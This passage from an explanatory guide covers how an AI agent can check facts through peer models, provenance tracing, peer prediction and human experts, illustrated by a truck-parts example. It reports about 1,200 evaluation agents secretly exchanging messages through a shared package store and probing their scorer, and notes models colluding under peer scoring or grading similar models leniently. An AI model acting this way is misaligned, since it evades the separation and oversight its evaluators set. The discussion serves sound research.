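The formula describes averages, so it is only a guide to votes. A vote's reliability depends on how often a majority errs together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. For example, two groups might each have three checkers, with each checker wrong half the time. In the first group, the number of wrong checkers on any question is always zero or two, while in the second it is always one or three. Every pair in both groups has a correlation of zero, but the first group is never unanimously wrong, while the second is unanimously wrong a quarter of the time.

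*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit in general and measures it on 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could get those problems right. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail only 2.1% of the problems.

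### Three causes of empty agreement

Agents can agree on a false claim because they learned the same mistakes in training, rely on the same source, or have seen each other's answers and conformed. Separating these causes is useful because a remedy for one may not address the others.

#### Common training

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Matches were more common between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer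 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Better models may not make better panels, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models when they compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for the graded models' accuracy. A parts agent that consults a peer much like itself is therefore likely to get a lenient check.

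Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

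Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the counted errors are differences of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7.

The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

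Asking one model many times is even riskier, because every run comes from the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, collected in sets of 50 runs per question. On graduate-level science questions, the largest version often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. A smaller version's answers were less consistent but slightly more accurate.

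The models in all these studies answered separately, so they can't have been conforming to one another. The most likely explanation is that they were trained on much the same text, though none of the studies isolates its effect. Goel and colleagues found that hard questions explained little of the trend, and that it was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

#### A common source

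Models with very different training will still agree on a falsehood if they all get it from the same source. Five peers might find "B replaces A" on five websites that all copied the forum post. Even if each peer reads its page correctly and reports it honestly, the company still has only one person's claim to rely on.

In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during an evaluation found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines what they came to believe. Agents had concluded from the evaluation's documentation that a scorer would inspect the records of their work to confirm that they had solved the task legitimately. One agent stated this, another agreed, and the belief spread and shaped the group's plans. The scorer existed but never inspected the records.

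The agents learned some true things about the scorer. Their traps caught signs of its activity, and they recovered part of the command that ran it. None of this showed whether the scorer read their records. The confirmations Simon describes on that question came from agents that had not seen it do so and were repeating the same belief.

Anyone could also post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. In response, about nineteen agents published cryptographic keys, and agents signed several hundred messages. A signature lets a reader check that the holder of a particular key wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. Some agents verified signatures, but not consistently. Signatures could show who had made the claim about the scorer, but they added no evidence that it was true.

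Simon explains the failure with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1967 theory of knowledge, in which a belief about the world counts as knowledge only if a causal chain connects it to the fact that makes it true. For part B, such a chain might run from the bolt holes to a mechanic's measurements and then to a peer that reads them. That peer's confirmation would be evidence, but confirmation from peers that have read only the post leaves the odds unchanged, however many of them there are.

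Simon worked from published investigations because the agents' full transcripts are not public. The episode therefore shows that an untested belief can spread this way, but not how often agents challenge such a belief instead of adopting it.

#### Conformity

Agents that start with different answers can also end up agreeing just because they have seen each other's answers. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this in people in 1951. His participants went along with the group on about 32% of the trials in which everyone else gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as its human baseline.

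*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open language models. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after being told that several peers unanimously agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact without options, such as "Which part replaces A?"

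Stronger models conform too, but more selectively. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model tested, mostly when the suggested answer was close to the model's own. Answers far from the model's own had almost no effect, and ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which conformity rose with the number of peers and how confident they sounded.

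The finding about close answers suggests that a group could drift in small steps. A peer that would reject B for a 2016 truck might agree that a part listed for 2020 also fits 2019, then 2018, and so on until it approves the order.

Changing an answer after hearing from others isn't always a mistake, since the others may be right. But the same paper on herding cites evidence that wrong peers cause harmful changes more often than correct peers cause helpful ones.

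### What can make agreement mean more

#### Sealed first answers

The simplest protection against conformity is to collect every peer's answer before any peer sees another's. This adds no work, because votes and debates both start with separate answers. The software should store these first answers permanently. If three peers accepted the fact before a discussion and five accept it afterwards, the company should count three acceptances.

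The question also has to be neutral. Models' answers tend to shift toward opinions in their input, so "Which parts, if any, can replace A on a 2016 truck?" is better than "B replaces A, doesn't it?"

Telling agents to stand by their answers is a poor substitute for sealing those answers. In the experiments with 23 open models, instructions that made models better at resisting wrong answers from peers also made models that had started out wrong more likely to reject correct ones. When a model has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on, an instruction can change which it favors but can't help it tell which is correct.

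Sealing does nothing about common training or a common source. Five peers can write down the same mistake in five sealed answers.

#### Different models and different evidence

Companies often try to reduce shared errors by choosing models from different families, which usually means different developers. Four studies allow a comparison. Kohli and Chen measured the correlations on benchmark questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged labels for online products. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The last two columns of the table apply the effective-number formula to a panel of five.

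| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Five from one family are worth | Five from different families are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Chen, 15 models | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Mixing model families helped in all four studies, but the gain was always worth less than one extra checker. The gain in errors caught can be even smaller. In one of the two analyses by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. In the other, mixed pairs accepted slightly more than same-family pairs, 8.9% against 8.4%. The checkers' own error rates matter as much as the correlation, so a company that picks a less accurate model for variety can lose the benefit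 of mixing.

Some pairs of models may be much more independent than these averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks. In Kohli's test, however, versions of the same two models were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.60. A company can't assume that two models that err independently on one kind of question will do so on another, so it has to test them on the kind of facts it needs to check.

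Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that needs no answer key. The company asks two peers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "B fits a 2016 truck" and "B does not fit a 2016 truck." If both peers accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

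Giving peers different evidence is probably more effective than choosing peers from different brands. One peer could read the manufacturer's catalog, another the repair manual, and a third the company's own maintenance records. A false forum post would then influence none of them. None of these studies measures how much this reduces shared errors, but the odds calculation supports the approach, because a peer's acceptance is stronger evidence when it depends on the part itself rather than on what somebody wrote about it.

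#### Tracing claims to their origin

Different pages may repeat the same source, so the agent also has to find out where the information on each page came from. Each peer lists the pages and notes behind its answer, and the software traces each item back as far as the provenance records allow. It then groups the answers by origin and counts each group once. If four of five answers trace back to the forum post and the fifth to a mechanic's report, the agent has two pieces of evidence. Companies can use this count in a rule, such as requiring two independent trusted sources before an agent may use a fact.

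Tracing the confirmations would have exposed the weakness in the 2026 belief, because they would have led back to a document and not to any observed inspection. It would not have shown that the belief was false. A claim with a fully documented origin can still be wrong, as the forum post may be.

Provenance records also have gaps. A website may copy the post without crediting it, and two pages may both depend on an old catalog that has disappeared. A peer that answers from its training can't reliably list the sources it learned from. The agent should treat answers it can't trace as possibly coming from the same source.

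#### Peer prediction

The remedies so far assume that peers report their conclusions honestly. A peer might instead save effort by guessing what the others will say, or deliberately mislead them. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules meant to reward honest reports even when nobody can check the answer. The method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts another participant's report.

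Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one peer is to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads a second peer's answer and makes the estimate again. The second peer's score is

log P(first peer's answer, given the second's) − log P(first peer's answer)

Suppose the first peer answered "B does not fit", and the expert initially gives that answer a probability of 0.5. If the second peer's explanation of the bolt holes raises the probability to 0.8, the explanation scores log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. An empty explanation that leaves the probability at 0.5 scores 0, and a misleading one that lowers it to 0.25 scores −0.69.

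Under certain assumptions, including that participants share initial expectations, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant can gain by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score also works in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method did better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly, but scoring took roughly two to three times as much computing as ordinary judging.

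However, a serious weakness of the method is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that uninformative equilibria can reward participants at least as well. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which people quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more, while people whose pay did not depend on their reports were more truthful. Other experiments have found honest reporting, so the human evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' guarantees cover a participant who lies alone, but not groups that collude.

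Participants can coordinate without planning together. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes work, while counting its grammatical errors is easy and gives every grader nearly the same result. Students can therefore agree reliably without judging the essay's quality. Gao and colleagues proved that if such low-effort signals exist, no general scoring rule based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honest, careful work earns the highest reward. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) adds that the rules can reward worse information more if the low-effort signals agree better than the careful ones. Peers judging the forum post could likewise coordinate on whether it includes a photograph.

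Peer prediction also can't correct a mistake that everyone honestly shares. If training has taught all the peers that B fits, their honest answers will predict one another well and earn high scores. The method is therefore most useful against peers that might deceive, and then only if developers train them on the score or the peers try to maximize it.

Gao and colleagues found a simpler scheme with stronger guarantees. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random sample of the essays. Students earn a reward for matching the evaluator on those essays and a fixed amount on the others. Because nobody's reward depends on what other students report, they gain nothing by coordinating. The scheme also needs fewer trusted grades than combining peer-prediction rules with an evaluator, under a condition that held for every applicable rule the researchers knew of. The truck company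 could have a mechanic judge one learned fact in twenty, chosen at random after the peers have answered, and score the peers only on those.

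## Asking human experts

A human expert may have evidence that no other agent has. A mechanic who has fitted part B knows how it held up, but may never have written that down where a model could read it. However, asking experts takes time and money, experts make mistakes, and on some questions they agree with one another only about half the time.

### What to put in the request

After the checks by its peers, the parts agent has narrowed its claim to trucks built after 2019. It could now send the company's mechanic this request:

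- Claim: part B can replace part A on our trucks built after 2019.
- Source: one forum post. The writer fitted B to a 2021 truck and reported no trouble after a week.
- Evidence for: the manufacturer's catalog lists B for these trucks.
- Evidence against: none found, but there are no reports from more than a week of driving, and the catalog doesn't cover high heat.
- Planned use: order one B today for a 2021 truck. If you accept the claim, the agent will also order B for the other 30 trucks of that age without asking again.
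- Your answer: yes, no, only under certain conditions, or cannot tell. Please add a reason.

The exact wording of the claim matters. If the agent only asks whether B is "any good", the mechanic may say yes with one truck in mind, and the agent may apply the answer to the whole fleet. Including the source and the evidence lets the mechanic see how weak the evidence is. The request should also state the planned use, because a sensible person might accept the risk of one order but not of thirty more.

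"Cannot tell" is also worth offering as an answer, since a busy mechanic without that option may just guess. In *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), specialists re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers use to test AI models. They judged each question, its official answer and the reasoning behind that answer separately, because any of the three can be wrong while the others are fine. When they couldn't settle an item, they also recorded why and what kind of specialist it would take. A parts agent with those two notes would know whom to ask next.

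### Whether to show the agent's own verdict

The request above leaves out the agent's conclusion. Including it would save time, because the mechanic could go straight to the weak point in the agent's reasoning, but it would also influence the mechanic's judgment.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strongly AI suggestions can influence experts. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still dropped from 82% to about 45%.

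Seeing the agent's own verdict can make an expert less likely to reject a false fact. This is a serious problem because an agent that asks about a false fact has often already come to believe it. Suppose a mechanic is asked about 100 false facts and would reject 80 of them unaided. If seeing the agent's favorable verdict cuts that to 45, the number of false facts the mechanic approves rises from 20 to 55.

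A safer procedure has two steps. First, the mechanic answers and the software stores the answer. Then the software shows the agent's verdict and reasons, and the mechanic can revise the answer. This is the same sealed first answer used with peer agents, applied to a person. To save time, the company can skip the second step whenever the two verdicts match.

Zhai and colleagues also kept the first human judgment separate from the AI models' answers. Outside specialists screened each exam question, while several models tried to answer it eight times. The models' answers helped identify questions on which people and models sharply disagreed. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and decided. Because they saw the models' answers, the radiologists' problem may have affected them too.

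### Errors that expert review let through

Humanity's Last Exam is a good test of expert review because specialists wrote its questions and other specialists approved them. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the biology and chemistry questions using both human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at about 18%, so even careful rechecks can evidently differ a good deal.

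The makers probably raised the error rate by accepting only questions that the AI models of the time failed, because a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. A company can create the same effect if its agent handles the easy facts itself and sends people only the ones that confuse it. The mechanic then sees a batch with unusually many errors, and a quick look will miss more of them than it would in an ordinary batch.

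Zhai and colleagues audited the whole exam. Of the 2,500 questions, 668, about a quarter, passed without changes. The reviewers corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. A question failed if it left out a necessary condition or gave its answer in the wrong format, and the unresolved group includes questions outside the reviewers' expertise, so the audit doesn't show that three quarters of the official answers were false.

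Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to a question, and internal experts then chose one or combined them. They attempted corrections only in fields where people can reliably determine what is correct, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Questions from fields with looser standards went to the unresolved group.

Eight AI models then took both versions of the exam. They scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised one, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Their closer agreement with the revised answers suggests that most of the corrections were good. But AI models had also helped screen the questions and suggest repairs, so this agreement is not fully independent evidence.

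The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides them into 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge.

An expert's approval therefore means little unless the company knows what the expert did. A mechanic who says "should be fine" between two jobs has done roughly what the exam's first reviewers did. The agent's record of the approval should include how long the mechanic spent and whether they opened the manual.

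### When experts disagree

Somebody could find the exam's errors by reading the literature, but many expert judgments have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such kind, judging which AI safety research proposals are worth pursuing.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, and used an AI model to write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, stated their confidence, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

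| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not bring the researchers closer to agreement overall, but strong confidence became informative after it. People who were still sure after an hour of argument agreed with outsiders about two thirds of the time. These judgments made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the estimate is rough. Still, the result supports asking experts how sure they are, and asking again after someone has challenged them.

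The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. An estimated 77% of other researchers' choices matched that researcher's preference. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Fable 5, scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

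The 77% describes relatively easy cases, because the researchers chose pairs on which somebody saw a clear difference. Across all the judgments, the experts predicted one another's judgments no better than chance. The figure also measures agreement, not correctness, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have led to better research.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 5%, it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question it was meant to address, and in 9% one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. These causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and a clearer request with the background attached might have prevented many of them.

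Most of the other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Asking a third expert about such a question shows how divided the field is but may not settle it. If two mechanics disagree about B because one cares more about getting trucks back on the road and the other about rare failures, the agent should report both views to whoever sets the company's policy.

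### Cost and delay

Careful judgment took a lot of time in the same study. Each researcher spent 90 minutes rating 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them, or ten minutes per proposal. With four researchers on each, the 135 proposals took 90 hours of expert time. Only 92 pairs met the standard for the final test, so each usable label took about an hour.

Software can check simple factual claims far more cheaply than people can. In 2024 Wei and colleagues compared paid annotators with an automated checker that splits a model's answer into single statements and searches the web for each one. The two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 statements. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with the software 76 times. The software cost $0.19 per answer and the annotators $4. But the annotators were not specialists, and web pages often cover the kind of statements they checked.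 The result is a good reason not to pay people to look things up, but it is little help in judging the value of expert judgment, such as a mechanic's.

Delay can be a bigger problem than price. Suppose the mechanic can spare two hours a day and needs ten minutes to check each fact, which allows twelve facts a day. If the agent sends twenty a day, the queue grows by eight a day and reaches 80 after two working weeks, which is nearly seven days of work. It will keep growing until the agent sends fewer facts or the company finds more experts.

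Some scientists may be in a similar position. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average (*AI in Science: Early Insights*, September 2026). But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

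### Sending each fact to the right reviewer

A company that can't show every fact to a person has to decide who sees which facts. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, built MAGG, a system that gives every new fact an owner. Its "domain experts" are AI agents with specialized instructions and memories, not people. But people could fill some of the same roles, and the procedure is a useful pattern for a company that wants them to.

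MAGG first extracts a fact from a document as three parts, such as "part B", "replaces", "part A". Another agent quotes the passage that supports the fact, and a third removes facts without adequate support. If an agent's confidence in its own output is below 0.7, three agents vote on the item before the next step.

The system then sends the fact to the reviewer who owns its subject. In a truck company, one reviewer might own brakes and another engines, and a fact that concerns both would go to both. The reviewer sees the quoted passage and related facts in the store, and can approve the new fact, reject it, revise it or escalate it. An escalated fact stays out of the store until somebody approves it. The system logs every decision and the reason for it.

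Revision is useful because many bad entries are nearly right. In one example, an agent read a sentence about "Minimum Bayes-Risk decoding", a technique in machine translation, but recorded only "Minimum Bayes-Risk". Its confidence was 0.62, so the system held the entry for review. Rejecting the entry would have discarded a true fact because one word was missing.

Bykampadi and colleagues tested four ways of accepting facts from 100 scientific documents and compared the results with a benchmark list. The figures below allow for small differences in wording.

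| What happened before a fact entered the store | Facts stored | Stored facts that matched the benchmark | Benchmark facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cleanup only | 2,881 | 11.9% | 49.0% |
| Check for a supporting passage | 2,912 | 12.3% | 51.0% |
| Review by one general agent | 1,599 | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| Review by domain owners | 1,077 | 24.0% | 36.9% |

Checking for a supporting passage made almost no difference. Compared with that check alone, review by domain owners kept out about two thirds of the entries that did not match the benchmark, but it also rejected more than a quarter of those that did. A stricter reviewer nearly always rejects more true facts along with the false ones, and a company that looks only at the errors left in its store won't notice the true facts it lost.

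The percentages of matching facts are low partly because the benchmark doesn't list every true statement in the documents. So people also judged 120 facts, without knowing which method had admitted them. The source passage at least partly supported 34 of the 40 facts that only the domain owners had admitted, compared with 25 of the 40 found only in the store without review. It supported all 20 facts that the owners had revised. The samples are small, but the results are in the same direction as the benchmark's.

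The two annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether the passage supported the fact, before a third person settled their differences. They agreed much more often than the safety researchers did, probably because their question was narrower and everything needed to answer it was on the page. An agent can often narrow a broad question too. For example, experts will answer "Do these two drawings show the same bolt pattern?" more consistently than "Is B a good substitute?"

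A narrow question can also exclude the knowledge that makes an expert useful. The annotators were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. Under that rule, "B replaces A" counts as supported because the forum post says so, but the company needs the mechanic to judge the claim using what he already knows.

The domain owners used about 1,300 tokens per fact, roughly ten times as many as the single general reviewer. If a million tokens cost $5, that is less than a cent per fact. A person who spent six minutes on each of the 2,912 candidate facts would need 291 hours. It therefore makes sense for agents to handle the routine decisions and for people to review the escalated facts and a random sample of the rest.

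### Asking as few questions as possible

An agent can also save experts' time by working out which questions it needs to ask. Theorists have studied learners that may decline to answer. In a 2008 version by Li, Littman and Walsh, the learner must either answer correctly or say it doesn't know, in which case it is told the answer.

Suppose the parts agent knows that B fits all trucks from some year onward, and that the year is one of the eight from 2016 to 2023, so it starts with eight possible rules. When a truck comes in and the remaining rules all agree on whether B fits, the agent acts without asking. If they disagree, it asks the mechanic and discards every rule the answer contradicts. The agent will never order a wrong part, and because each answer removes at least one rule, it will ask at most seven questions, however many trucks it handles. If it can choose which truck to ask about,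 it can halve the list each time and finish in three questions.

This guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the mechanic is always right and that the true rule is on the list. If the fit depends on the engine and not the year, all the remaining rules can agree on a wrong answer. The agent will then order the part without asking, because the rules agree.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell relaxed some of these assumptions in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, some of which can do irreparable harm, and can ask a mentor what to do. They score the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series, which they get by multiplying its chances of avoiding one at each decision. An agent that is 99% safe on each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them safely.

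Plaut and colleagues show that if a mentor's behavior can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent must either keep asking questions at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. They also give a method for cases where the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn by standard methods and the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Under this method, the share of decisions that need a question shrinks toward zero, while the agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor can end up just as careless.

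#### Recognizing when to ask

An agent may not recognize that it needs help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and reaching the wall both fitted its training equally well, so the agent had no way to tell which goal its developers wanted.

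The researchers then let the agent call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level, and compared several rules for when to call. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than calling at random. The two best rules were simple. One had the agent call when even its preferred action had a low probability, and the other gave it a fixed chance of calling at every step.

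The second rule works because an agent chasing the wrong goal stays in the level longer, which gives it more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this is good enough only because running to the wall does no harm. A parts agent that orders the wrong brake part does the damage in one step, and asking for help an hour later won't undo it. Plaut therefore wants agents to act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing.

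Plaut prefers that agents ask questions rather than be supervised constantly, because one person can then look after many agents. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals would not ask, and presents the method as part of training rather than as a way to catch agents that misbehave after release. A company that uses the method still needs some checks that don't rely on the agent to start them.

#### Counting the bother

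Even necessary questions annoy people, and an annoyed expert answers carelessly or not at all. Some models therefore account for how much each interruption bothers the person. Robin Cohen and colleagues, for example, add up a person's recent interruptions, giving each one less weight as time passes. Suppose a question counts as one point and loses half its weight every hour. A mechanic who got questions one, two and three hours ago has a total of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 0.9 points. Three questions in the last few minutes come to nearly 3. Another question would bother the mechanic much more in the second case, so the agent should save it for later unless the order is urgent.

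### An agent that asked 236,000 people

An agent can also learn from experience which questions people are willing to answer. Stanford's *Is This a Deer I See?* describes an agent that Ranjay Krishna and colleagues presented in 2022. For eight months it looked at pictures on a photo-sharing platform and asked some 236,000 people about them, including many who had taken the pictures. By the end, its ability to recognize new visual information in such pictures had more than doubled.

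The agent adjusted its questions to the replies it got. People might answer "What type of animal is that?" with a joke or not at all, but "Is that a dog I see?" was more likely to get a useful reply, such as "No, that's a deer." The agent periodically retrained itself on everything it had collected, which changed its later questions.

An agent can safely include its guess when it asks people what they saw, as in "Is that a dog I see?", but it should follow the advice to hide its verdict when it asks them to weigh uncertain evidence. The difference is probably in what the person already knows. A photographer who stood in front of a deer will not be persuaded that it was a dog. A mechanic who has never fitted B is more like a radiologist with an ambiguous image, and may well go along with the agent's suggestion.

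Choosing whom to approach also gave the agent some protection against planted answers. Anyone could address Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and it soon began to repeat the offensive posts that people fed it. Users could not start a conversation with Krishna's agent, so they had no easy way to organize an attack. Similarly, a dealer with unsold Bs can post on a forum whenever he likes, but he can't make the parts agent ask him. Krishna acknowledges that an agent may still pick up the biases of the people it does ask. The doubled recognition shows that the answers were useful on the whole, but not how often individual answers were wrong.

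### Choosing between experts

It was easy to see that photographers would know, but in a technical dispute it can be much harder to tell whom to believe. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher whose theory of knowledge Simon applied to the OpenAI agents, described the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who hears two experts contradict each other can't settle the matter directly, because the novice lacks the expertise to do so.

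Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can still use when two experts disagree: the arguments they exchange, the views of other experts, the opinions of people who can assess expertise (including those who award qualifications), signs of bias, and track records. Suppose the mechanic thinks B will overheat on mountain roads, and an engineer who works for the dealer says it won't.

The parts agent can follow their argument and notice whether the engineer answers the point about heat, but the engineer may just be the better debater. As with peers, other experts add weight only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Qualifications show that somebody once judged these people competent, though perhaps at a different job. Their interests may also bias them, since the dealer profits if the company buys B and the mechanic has to repair whatever breaks.

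Goldman thought that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. He argued that novices can judge whether an expert's past claims were true because many such claims become easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happened. Likewise, a mechanic's claim that a part will last 50,000 miles is hard to assess until the truck has driven that far.

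An agent is better placed than most novices to judge experts by their track records, because its software can record every prediction and compare it with what happened. It should keep separate scores for each subject, since a person who is reliable on brakes may be guessing about electronics. Some of the safety researchers had to rate proposals outside their expertise, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match people more closely to their specialties. The records take time to become useful, though. If the mechanic has been right 9 times out of 10 and the engineer 7 times out of 10, the gap could easily be luck.

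### What a machine-checked result means in practice

Companies sometimes need experts even when a program has confirmed that a result is true. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems far faster than expected. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, had confirmed the proofs.

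Lean could not be used to check whether the encryption people were adopting was still safe. A panel of cryptographers examined that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026). The panel found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. It also expected the attack to improve, and advised organizations to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems.

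The finding about the standards depends on how the problems in the theorem relate to those the standards use, and other specialists can check that reasoning line by line. The expectation that the attack will improve is a forecast about future research, so it deserves less confidence than the theorem. Organizations that rely on the forecast should be ready to revise their plans as new results come in.

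## Holding untested knowledge apart for limited use

A busy mechanic may take days to answer, and some facts never reach an expert. Until someone has judged a fact, the agent can keep it as provisional knowledge and use it only in limited ways. The company's software must then mark the fact with its origin, copy the mark to everything the agent derives from it, restrict how the agent uses marked facts, promote facts that meet set conditions, and retire facts that have expired.

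### Marking a fact with its origin

The software should write the mark when the agent stores the fact, because the origin is hard to reconstruct later. It should take the origin from the channel the fact came through and ignore what the text claims about itself, since anyone can type "confirmed by the manufacturer" into a forum post. The entry for the narrowed claim about part B might look like this:

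- Claim: part B can replace part A on trucks built after 2019.
- Origin: a public forum, with the address, the date and the name of the agent that read it.
- Other evidence: the manufacturer's catalog, with its edition.
- Status: provisional.
- Allowed uses: show it to a person, guide a search, draft an order.
- Expires: in 60 days, or when the manufacturer issues a new catalog.

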